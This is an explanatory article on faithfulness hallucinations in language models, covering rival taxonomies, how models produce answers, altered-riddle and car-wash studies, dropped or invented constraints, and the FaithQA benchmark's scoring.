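# Faithfulness hallucinations in language models: answers that depart from the question, the supplied text or their own reasoning

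## What a faithfulness hallucination is

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers say a model hallucinates when it produces fluent, plausible text without a proper basis. The best-known kind of hallucination is a factual error, such as an invented court case or a wrong date. A faithfulness hallucination is an answer that departs from what the user asked, the text the user supplied, or the model's own earlier steps, even if everything in the answer is true.

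*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives three examples of faithfulness hallucinations. In the first, a user asks a model to translate the question "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and the model replies that the capital of France is Paris. In the second, a user asks for a summary of a paragraph that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. In the third, a user asks the model to solve 2x + 3 = 11 step by step. The model subtracts 3 from both sides to get 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and gives x = 3 instead of 4.

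The reply about Paris is an *instruction inconsistency*, which means the output does something other than what the user asked. Huang and colleagues apply the term only to unintended departures from harmless requests, so a refusal on safety grounds does not count. The Nile summary is a *context inconsistency* because it contradicts text supplied in the prompt. The algebra is a *logical inconsistency*, their term for output whose steps contradict one another or do not lead to its conclusion.

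Paris is the capital of France, so a fact-checker would pass the reply, but it doesn't give the user the Spanish sentence they asked for. A reader can find the error only by comparing the answer with the request. In the Nile example, the error is likewise the mismatch with the paragraph, whether or not the claim about the river is correct.

Huang and colleagues distinguish these failures from *factuality hallucinations*, which is output that conflicts with facts about the world or can't be checked against them. For example, a model contradicts the historical record if it credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A model might also claim that the building of the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

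An answer's faithfulness is independent of its truth. In *Mycelium*, a study of benchmarks for hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat each claim as supported, contradicted or undetermined relative to a body of evidence. That evidence may be a supplied document or the state of the world at a given time, so a claim can be supported by one but not the other. For example, a summary that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful to the article even though it is false.

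Which evidence ought to prevail is not always obvious. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and then, when a user asks where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call that a hallucination; one who works on general question answering might not. Their proposal is to make the choice explicit. An evaluator names a reference world *W* (a document, a database, the real world) and a conflict policy *P*, which settles what happens when two sources disagree. An output written in reply to an input *x* then hallucinates if it contains at least one claim *c* for which

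$$T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false},$$

where *T* assigns every claim the value true, false or unknown. With the passage as the reference world, the reply about Holmes is false; with the real world in its place, the reply is true. Context inconsistency is, on this view, falsehood within a very small world.

### The older division

According to Liu and colleagues, researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence, and researchers in summarisation then applied it to summaries that their documents did not support. Both tasks always had a source text, so two categories were enough. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, and an *extrinsic* one adds something that a reader cannot verify from it. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, use a question about the author of *Pride and Prejudice*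 as an example. The answer "Charles Dickens" is intrinsic because it contradicts the reference text. An answer that names the right author but adds that the manuscript was finished in 1797 is extrinsic if the reference doesn't give that date, even though the date may well be correct.

Huang and colleagues replaced this pair because people now use language models as general assistants. Often there is no source document, most of the visible errors concern facts, and users give instructions of every kind. The old division has no place for the reply about Paris or the botched equation. The new scheme still covers unsupported additions. If a model assumes that a nurse is a woman when the supplied text doesn't specify the nurse's sex, Huang and colleagues classify that as context inconsistency, together with outright contradictions. The older terms are still widely used.

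### Rival classifications

Later authors have mostly kept the distinction between factuality and faithfulness but changed the categories under it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, make logical inconsistency a separate class rather than a type of unfaithfulness. Their formal definitions give a reason for separating the two. A response is unfaithful if it fails to satisfy some instruction in the query, so checking for this requires the query. It is logically inconsistent if two of its own propositions contradict each other, which can be checked from the response alone. In practice the classes overlap. In one of their examples, a user asks about Joe Biden's achievements as US president. The model gives the wrong year for the start of his term, introduces an account of his record, and then describes a tariff policy from Donald Trump's presidency. Li and colleagues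 find a factual error, a contradiction and a failure of faithfulness in this response.

How much the placement of logical errors matters depends on the task. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of one model's answers in Arabic, also has logical inconsistency as a top-level class, beside context inconsistency. But factual contradictions, context inconsistencies and fabrications account for 97.4% of its erroneous passages, so classifying the logical errors differently would hardly change the overall breakdown, though it would in mathematics.

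Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, keep logical inconsistency within faithfulness but divide the category differently, into conflict with the instruction, content that goes beyond the supplied material, and conflict with what the model wrote earlier. The Nile summary does not clearly fit any of these types, because it contradicts its source rather than adding to it.

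Huang and colleagues do not name omission as a type of faithfulness hallucination. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an error detector on an eleven-type taxonomy that includes omission when the task calls for a complete account of the supplied text. Li and colleagues would also count it. If a user asks when Biden took office and whom he defeated, they would consider a reply with only the date a mild faithfulness hallucination.

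Whether omissions count as hallucinations matters in medical record-keeping. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* covers five AI products that write clinical notes from recorded consultations, and omissions made up on average 76.3% of their errors. Other researchers count omissions separately from hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues, cited in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, evaluated 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. A hospital that compared products only on their hallucination rates would miss the more common type of error.

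Researchers disagree most sharply about arithmetic errors. The survey's example of a logical inconsistency is a mistake in dividing 8 by 2, which should give 4. Alansari and Luqman likewise list "5 + 5 × 5 = 50" as a logical inconsistency. Calculation errors also appear as a type of hallucination in *FG-PRM* (2024), on mathematical reasoning, and in *HalluScope* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text.

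Others distinguish a wrong input from a wrong result. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) describes a program that inserts errors into worked solutions. For a "hallucination error", it replaces a number on the left of an equation with a random one. For a "calculation error", it changes the result on the right. Only the first departs from the prompt, because a calculation error still starts from the right numbers.

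*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of such a line. The team, largely staff of a company that runs online calculators, gave 500 everyday calculation problems to five models available in October 2025. Those models are now old, but the way the team classified their errors is still instructive. Calculation slips made up 33.4% of the errors, and rounding or precision another 34.7%. Hallucination, which the team defined as invented data, constants or references, made up 0.1%.

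In a further 4.7% of the errors, the model misread, dropped or swapped values. One problem gave a total current of 5 milliamps for a circuit with seven LEDs, but a model applied 5 milliamps to each LED and answered 294 milliwatts instead of 42. Under Huang and colleagues' definitions, this is a context inconsistency because the answer misreports the prompt. Hallucinations therefore make up 0.1% of the same set of errors under the narrow definition, about 5% if misread values are included, and about 38% if arithmetic slips are also included.

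A percentage reduction in "hallucinations" therefore means little unless the researchers reporting it define the word, which is why Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing headline scores across benchmarks. Many authors are vague about the definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title. They found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, the core of the strict definition they themselves favour.

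Different papers can even use the same term in opposite senses. Kim and colleagues use *confabulation* for an error that persists however the question is reworded or the sampling settings are changed. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for a wrong answer that is arbitrary, meaning that it may change when only the random seed changes. That paper also treats systematic failures of reasoning separately, on the grounds that they have a different cause.

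The right remedy for a hallucination depends on its cause. A calculator, for example, can correct a division error but not a misreading of a document. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that the mitigation methods worked far better on errors that some rewording could correct than on errors that persisted through every rewording.

Liu and colleagues go further and exclude instruction-following errors from hallucination, because a model may have an accurate picture of the world and still pursue the wrong goal. The reply about Paris would not be a hallucination under this definition, which is coherent and useful for deciding whether a model needs better information. The broader definition is more practical for a user checking an answer against a request. Omissions, misread values and arithmetic errors all make the answer fall short of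 the request, though they need to be counted separately.

### How a model produces an answer

The causes of these failures lie in how the models work. A model reads and writes *tokens*: words, parts of words or groups of digits, so a long number may arrive in several pieces. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

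$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The model's own output thus becomes part of the text it continues from. Once it has written "x = 3", everything it writes afterward depends on that line as well as on the original equation.

A model's *context* is everything it can read at a given moment, including the *system prompt* (instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the developer), the messages, any documents and the output so far. The network uses the context through *attention*. At each token, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens and combines information from them in those proportions. The weights sum to one, so a longer context divides the same total among more tokens. Instructions influence the answer through the same mechanism as all other text.

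The model also uses *learned knowledge*, which papers usually call parametric knowledge. This is what training has stored in the network's numerical weights, and it stays fixed while people use the model. The model combines context and learned knowledge into a single set of probabilities, and nothing in the output shows whether "mountain ranges" came from the user's paragraph or from some other text about rivers.

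Language models are trained in stages. In *pretraining*, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and training slightly adjusts its weights after each error to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but doesn't necessarily do what a user wants. Given a translation exercise, it might write a second exercise instead of doing the first. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training on instructions paired with suitable responses.

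The next stage is *preference training*. In the common version that Huang and colleagues describe, people rank different responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning, which trains with rewards rather than examples, then makes the language model more likely to write responses that the second model scores highly. AI raters can replace the people. Raters usually, but not always, prefer responses that do what the prompt required.

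Developers have since added *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This stage produces *reasoning models*, which write out long intermediate working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The chain of thought becomes part of the context, so it can support the answer or introduce a mistake into it. If the program checks only the final result, training does not penalize a faulty step in an attempt that reaches the right number.

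### The other meaning of "faithfulness"

"Faithfulness" has a second meaning in the term *chain-of-thought faithfulness*, which refers to whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reached its answer. The survey by Yang and colleagues covers both senses, with faithfulness hallucinations in its chapter on hallucination and the faithfulness of explanations in its chapter on explainability.

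An output can easily have one of these properties without the other. Suppose 2x + 3 = 11 appeared so often in training that a model produces the answer 4 directly from learned knowledge, then writes out correct algebra. The output does what the user asked and its steps lead to its conclusion, so it contains no faithfulness hallucination, but the algebra misreports where the answer came from. The model that wrote x = 3 may have reached 3 through the faulty division it shows, in which case its working accurately records how it got the wrong answer.

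## Answering a familiar question instead of the one asked

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve, because Monday is three days after Friday. A language model may still answer that the horse is named Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) uses these two versions to introduce a failure in which a model answers a familiar question that resembles the one it received.

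The model probably makes this error because the altered riddle shares nearly all its words with a text that is common in training data, so the learned solution to the original is a probable continuation. The word "Monday" should make that solution improbable, but it is only one word in an otherwise familiar passage. If the model gives it too little weight, it ignores the word or explains it away, for example by replying that the cowboy rode a horse called Friday and left on a Monday. That reply is consistent with the prompt, but it resolves a contradiction that the prompt no longer contains.

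### How a shortcut can outweigh the prompt

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this account into a probability model. Their example is a question that many models get wrong: should I walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The prompt contains two cues, which they call *keys*. "50 metres" goes with a common task, choosing a means of transport by distance. "Car wash" goes with a rarer one, checking that the car will be there. The probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *z* is a weighted sum over all pairs of a key *k* and a task *t*:

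$$P(y\mid z)=\sum_{k,t}P(k,t\mid z)\,P(y\mid z;k,t).$$

Call the pair that leads to the wrong answer the shortcut. Let $f_s$ be how often the shortcut occurred in training, and $q_s$ the probability that a model following it gives the wrong answer. Let $f_c$ be how often the correct pair occurred, and $q_c$ the probability that a model following it gives the right answer. Hu and colleagues show that, approximately,

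$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid z)}{P(\text{right}\mid z)}\gtrsim\frac{f_s\,q_s}{f_c\,q_c}.$$

They assume that $q_s$ is at least as large as $q_c$, so the wrong answer wins whenever the shortcut is the more frequent pair.

The proof also assumes that the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two keys, which comes close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. Hu and colleagues defend this assumption for cues that rarely appeared together in training. They also give a weaker version, in which the prompt can shift the odds only by a limited factor. Suppose the shortcut is twenty times as common as the correct pair, and the prompt's wording favours the correct pair by five to one. The shortcut still leads by four to one. If the wording favoured the correct pair by thirty to one, the model would answer correctly. This version is more believable, and it allows for the many prompts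 that models get right.

To test the idea, Hu and colleagues built TrapQA, a pair of question sets that models answer without web search. The larger set has 2,925 questions about scientists with similar careers. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two candidates, then adds a fact that excludes one. For example, one question describes a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture, became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society and never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The candidates are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the last condition excludes Einstein.

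Error rates ranged from 2.50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a low thinking setting to 37.23% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini also helped write the questions, which may have inflated its lead.

Hu and colleagues then asked each model, in separate conversations, whether each candidate met the decisive condition. In the example above, they asked whether Einstein had won the physics Nobel and whether Witten had. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on low thinking answered both questions correctly for 76% of the items, yet it chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Across the eight model settings, between 36% and 80% of the errors fell on items where the model had both facts right. These shares somewhat overstate what the models knew, because a model guessing independently on two yes-or-no questions would get both right a quarter of the time. The models could compare two candidates when they did not also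 have to recall the facts. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight settings made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.38%.

The second set requires no specialist knowledge. It has 500 everyday choices, such as whether to tow a trailer or walk without it to an inspection where the tester is waiting to check the trailer's brake battery. DeepSeek chose wrongly in 36.4% of cases, Claude in 16.2%, GPT in 8.8% and Gemini in 3.6%.

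These results show that models can fail to use information they have learned, but they don't establish that frequency in training is the cause. Hu and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not measure how often the pairs occurred in it. They used fame as a rough substitute, but errors were less common in every model setting when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what the frequency explanation predicts. They conclude that the shortcut must be an association between a particular person and a particular attribute, which may be right but is harder to test.

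*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models weigh cues against each other. The researchers used seven models with public weights, so they could read off the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive". They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. All seven models produced car-wash curves with the same shape as their coffee-shop curves, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. A model that treated the car as a requirement at the car wash would have answered "drive" at every distance, but six of the seven preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee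 shop 10 metres away. The need for the car acted as one more consideration added to the total, much as in the weaker version of Hu and colleagues' model.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each, so they must be a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so they can be four people. The researchers gave all 60 items, original and altered, to nine models ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 adults six items each, three original and three altered.

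The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, answering 80.5% correctly, compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models treated the riddle as a trick question.

These figures use a lenient answer key, which the researchers adopted after finding that some items had more than one valid answer. In their version of the cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, and the answer that his horse is named Sunday counts as correct. Accuracy therefore understates how often the models applied a trick that the question did not need, which they did in 49.7% of responses to altered riddles, compared with 11.6% for people. Under the stricter key the researchers had originally planned, all nine models still did worse on the altered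 riddles.

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the original riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word.

| Model | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Originals completed almost verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
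| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Models that reproduced more of the riddles also solved more of them. Within a model, recalling a riddle one standard deviation better was associated with 43% higher odds of solving it and 24% lower odds of solving its altered version. If this were only because some riddles are easier than others, the odds would have changed in the same direction for both versions.

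The exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but adapted to most of the changes. A model that has memorised a riddle therefore doesn't always repeat the original answer. Fascendini and colleagues don't explain the difference between the two models.

A user who asks the altered question needs an answer to that question, and the people in Fascendini and colleagues' experiment, who read the same wording as the models, mostly answered it literally. The other models' answers may still be defensible, because a question ending in "How is that possible?" nearly always has a trick. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for one may be sound statistical inference.

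Somewhat newer models have related problems. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that look like ordinary planning problems, full of numbers, but cannot be carried out as described. One kind involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the obstacle and declined to produce a plan in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, while eight of the twelve models did so in less than 30%. Wu and colleagues kept only items that a strong model had already failed, so the scores are weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use. Some models also identified the obstacle but produced a plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of cases, more often than it declined.

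### Whether reasoning helps

All nine models in the riddle experiment answered without extended reasoning. A chain of thought might help a model work out that Friday plus three days is Monday, but studies from 2025 report conflicting results on whether such reasoning helps with altered puzzles.

The most pessimistic result comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They altered 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 variations on classic puzzles. One variation is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, in which each pair produces a new pair every month once it matures, so the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5. In the variation, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so there is only ever one pair. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits must be *temporarily* infertile and calculated the usual sequence. Another prompt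 stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs). The model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

Some of the models in this study can run with reasoning on or off, so the two modes can be compared directly. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B scored 67.7% with reasoning off and 37.2% with it on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 73.3% to 52.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Jang and colleagues also calculated scores for only the attempts in which an AI judge decided that the model had understood the altered conditions. Qwen3-32B still fell from 74.3% to 38.3%, so by that measure it had understood the conditions and then overridden them.

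Cutting the reasoning short was not a good remedy. A tight limit on reasoning length raised Qwen3-32B's score on this measure from 33% to 54% on the altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but lowered the score from 75% to 31% on the original problems.

Two other studies found that reasoning models did better than models without extended reasoning. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious and called the results *unpuzzles*. GPT-4o, which does not use extended reasoning, solved 75.3% of the puzzles and 19.6% of the unpuzzles. The reasoning model o1 solved 86.7% of the puzzles and 59.8% of the unpuzzles, and its successor o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%.

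In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 puzzles. o3 solved 59.7% of the variations and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o did not, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 did not. However, the two models differ in more than reasoning, so neither study isolates the effect of reasoning as well as a test of one model with reasoning switched on and off would.

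Hu and colleagues made that kind of comparison on newer models, and reasoning mostly helped. More thinking cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on the scientist questions from 23.9% to 6.2%. DeepSeek's error rate was 10.6% with reasoning and 37.2% without it. GPT-5.2 improved only slightly, from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse. Results were also mixed on *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of trick questions. On the tricks that depend on the scope of a word or phrase, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 13.3 points and lowered Claude Opus's by 20.

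One plausible explanation is the kind of detail involved. "Never won the Nobel Prize" is an ordinary condition, and a model that takes longer has more opportunity to check it. In a Fibonacci problem, "permanently infertile" looks like a mistake, and a long chain of thought gives the model more room to argue that the user must have meant something else. The age of the models may also matter, since Jang and colleagues tested systems from 2024 and 2025. Running the altered riddles on current models with reasoning on and off would help separate the two explanations.

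### Right answers to the wrong problem

So far I have treated a correct answer as a success, but a model can carry over the old problem and still give the right answer, as one of the unpuzzles shows. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

In the original, the answer is no. Each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons became one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so their difference at the start would have to be a multiple of 3. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

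Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. Now each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon. The model o1 correctly answered yes, but it reused the old argument to get there. It worked out a similar invariant, found that it did not rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. Failing to prove that something is impossible does not show that it is possible, and o1 never described the meetings that would turn every chameleon maroon.

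Malek and colleagues use the term *context corruption* for wrong or superfluous material carried over from the original puzzle. They found it in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, six of which still had the correct final answer. Another 22 had the wrong answer and were almost identical to the original puzzle's solution. Context corruption also appeared in 76 of GPT-4o's solutions, 13 of which had the correct answer. A test that checks only final answers would count these correct answers as successes, but a user who relied on the reasoning would be misled.

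Li and colleagues point out that a model will also pass the car-wash test if it has learned that "drive" is the safe reply to such questions. To detect this, they wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a small edit reverses the sensible choice, for example by replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. They scored each model by how much more often it chose the cautious option when the situation required it than when it did not. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the edit made no difference.

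DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88, about level with human raters at 0.87, and the other nine models scored lower. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that was present, but in 18% of trials without a constraint it behaved as if there were one. All ten models acted on an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one.

The pairs also help test whether better prompts can fix the problem. Wu and colleagues report that prompting alone closes much of the gap on their requests. Li and colleagues found that a prompt which raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with a hidden constraint did not improve its score on the pairs. The prompt seems to have made the model more cautious in general. Wu and colleagues' requests are all impossible, so a model that had become more cautious about every request would also do well on them. Their result therefore needs to be checked with pairs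 too.

### Do models only recall?

Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic but a new setting, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. Every model did better on the reworded version. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The familiar wording had kept the models from solving some problems they could work out. These results are a good reason to doubt the paper's conclusion that language models "mimic training data rather than performing true reasoning".

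Disguising a problem makes models less accurate when the familiar answer is correct. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports an average fall of over 20% when its questions hid well-known probability paradoxes behind new wording. Familiar wording can also mislead a model when the stored answer doesn't fit, as happened with the paper's altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the standard problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal that it has no prize, and the contestant does better to switch. In the altered version it is better to stay, but several models still answered "switch".

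Paired questions show this well because the two versions share their topic, length and format, so a large drop in accuracy must come from the edit. But the drop does not show that the models rely only on recall. A model that only recited the original answers would score close to zero on the altered riddles, whereas the nine models averaged about half and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 86%.

A "wrong" answer is also not always clearly a failure. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues adapted a puzzle in which three ants on the corners of a triangle each set off in a random direction. The ants avoid a collision in only two of the eight equally likely combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the intended answer is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One explicitly interpreted the phrase as picking a direction at random,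 which is a fair guess at what the writer of such an odd sentence meant. An answer to an altered riddle about lions is harder to defend. In the original, the lions have not eaten for three years and are dead. The altered version changed this to three days, but the model still answered that the lions would probably have died.

The comparison with people also needs care, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few trials in which a participant already knew the riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles the models had memorised. People who know a standard solution can also get stuck on it, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. A fairer comparison would give the altered riddles to people who know the originals well.

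*MedEinst* (2026) applies the same method to medicine, altering cases so that the familiar diagnosis no longer fits. Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave the familiar diagnosis in 60.9% of the altered cases, more often than some less capable models. There was no meaningful link between a model's size and how often it made this error.

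## Leaving out conditions and inventing new ones

A model can recognise the user's question and still drop one of its conditions. In one test, GPT-4o was asked to name three European explorers who had sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. Its list began with Ferdinand Magellan, whom it described as "originally from Portugal".

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, describe such errors as a mismatch between two sets of constraints. A constraint is a single requirement that the prompt places on the answer, and *C(q)* is the set of all the constraints in a query *q*. A faithful model would produce an answer *y* that depends on *C(q)*. In practice the model often answers as if the query contained a different set, written *Ĉ(q)*:

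$$y\sim P(\,\cdot\mid\hat C(q)),\qquad \hat C(q)\neq C(q).$$

In the Magellan answer, *Ĉ(q)* lacks the exclusion of England and Portugal. The set can also include something the prompt doesn't contain. If a user asks for a comparison of three articles but pastes in only two, a model that summarises all three has invented the third. Hao and colleagues call a dropped constraint an *omission* and an invented or altered one a *misinterpretation*.

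This notation describes the error but does not explain it. Nobody can observe *Ĉ(q)* directly, and inferring it from the answer can mislead. GPT-4o's remark about Portugal suggests that the exclusion affected what it wrote about Magellan, but not whether it chose him. Hao and colleagues saw this error mostly when the wrong answer was famous. This fits the idea that a familiar answer can outweigh the prompt, although Hu and colleagues' results on fame suggest the opposite.

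### The FaithQA benchmark

Hao and colleagues built FaithQA, a benchmark of 20,068 problems, 5,000 of which test for omissions. In 3,000 of them, the model must list things that meet several conditions, and in the other 2,000 it must write stories or poems that obey rules such as exactly seven words per line. The remaining 15,068 problems refer to several texts, one of which the researchers removed, and a good reply points out that it is missing. In some of these, the model must judge how well a response answers a query, using an article, but the query, response or article is missing. In the rest, it must compare or summarise three articles, but the prompt contains only two.

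The team tested seven models on random samples of the problems. All seven, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and none is a reasoning model, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o gave a flawless reply to only 6% to 12% of the problems with a missing text, depending on the task, and no model exceeded 29% on any of these tasks. When the missing text was an article, GPT-4o made one up in 81% to 95% of its failures, depending on the topic. In some replies, models labelled the third article hypothetical and then analysed it anyway.

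Hao and colleagues also compared "easy" problems, which had up to four constraints, with "hard" ones, which had more. Performance usually declined as constraints were added, though not as consistently as they report. On stories, all seven models did worse on the hard problems, and GPT-4o's share of flawless answers fell from 53% to 22%. On lists, the share of flawless answers fell in 16 of 21 comparisons and rose in the other five, including from 48% to 66% for Llama 3 70B on questions about culture.

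The list questions are a poor test of the effect of the number of constraints, because the researchers wrote the easy ones about well-known subjects and the hard ones about obscure subjects. A model might fail a hard question because it knows little about the topic. The researchers chose the story constraints at random from a pool of 40, which makes that comparison cleaner.

Among the flawed lists, 84% to 98% of Llama 3 8B's and 30% to 64% of GPT-4o's contained no factual error. By Hao and colleagues' own definition of the measure, this means a fact-checker could catch an error in a larger share of GPT-4o's flawed lists, which contradicts their conclusion that fact-checking works less well on larger models.

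### A score that forgives a broken condition

To grade answers, Hao and colleagues devised the Constraint Score. GPT-4o splits the query into constraints, sorts them into three classes, and decides whether the answer meets each one. Mandatory constraints cover the subject, action, place and time, and have a weight of 3. Important constraints cover qualifiers and quantities, with a weight of 2. Everything else is optional, with a weight of 1. If *S(c,y)* is 1 when answer *y* meets constraint *c* and 0 when it does not, the score is

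$$CS(q,y)=10\times\frac{\sum_{g}\alpha_g\sum_{c\in C_g(q)}S(c,y)}{\sum_{g}\alpha_g\,|C_g(q)|},$$

where *g* runs over the three classes and $\alpha_g$ is the weight of each class.

The method treats exclusions as optional. The table shows one reasonable way to split the explorers query, for an answer whose only fault is Magellan's birthplace.

| Constraint | Class | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
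| The people are explorers | Mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| They circumnavigated the globe | Mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| They did so before the 18th century | Mandatory | 3 | Yes |
| They are European | Important | 2 | Yes |
| There are three of them | Important | 2 | Yes |
| None was born in England or Portugal | Optional | 1 | No |

The answer earns 13 of 14 points, a score of 9.3, and the paper treats 9 or above as strong adherence, even though the user explicitly ruled out Portugal. The score would fall to 8.7 if the exclusion were classed as important and to 8.1 if it were mandatory. Magellan also died in the Philippines before his expedition completed the voyage. A judge who marked the answer down for that as well would give it 7.1 under the original weights, still just above the range that the paper associates with major failures.

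Changing the weights cannot fix this, because the score is an average and the user needs every condition to hold. An answer with the right century but the wrong country still fails the user. Hao and colleagues also report how often an answer scored a full 10, which is the more useful measure. The percentages of flawless answers above are based on it.

Human graders worked out Constraint Scores for 1,000 answers, following the same rubric as GPT-4o. Measured against their scores, GPT-4o's had a mean squared error of 0.50, compared with 4.72 for an AI judge that gave a single overall mark. This agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the rubric much as people do, but it doesn't show whether the rubric weighs an exclusion properly.

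AI judges can also overlook violations. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models up to ten instructions that a program could check, keeping the underlying task the same. With ten instructions, the program found that 21.3% of answers obeyed all of them, while GPT-4o, acting as judge, passed 65.7% of the answers.

### How adherence falls as instructions accumulate

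More recent studies mostly rely on programs for this reason, and they agree that models often fail when many requirements must hold at once. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a model meets each of *k* constraints with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it meets them all with probability

$$P(\text{all met})=p^k.$$

A model that is right 90% of the time on each constraint will satisfy seven together in only 48% of its answers.

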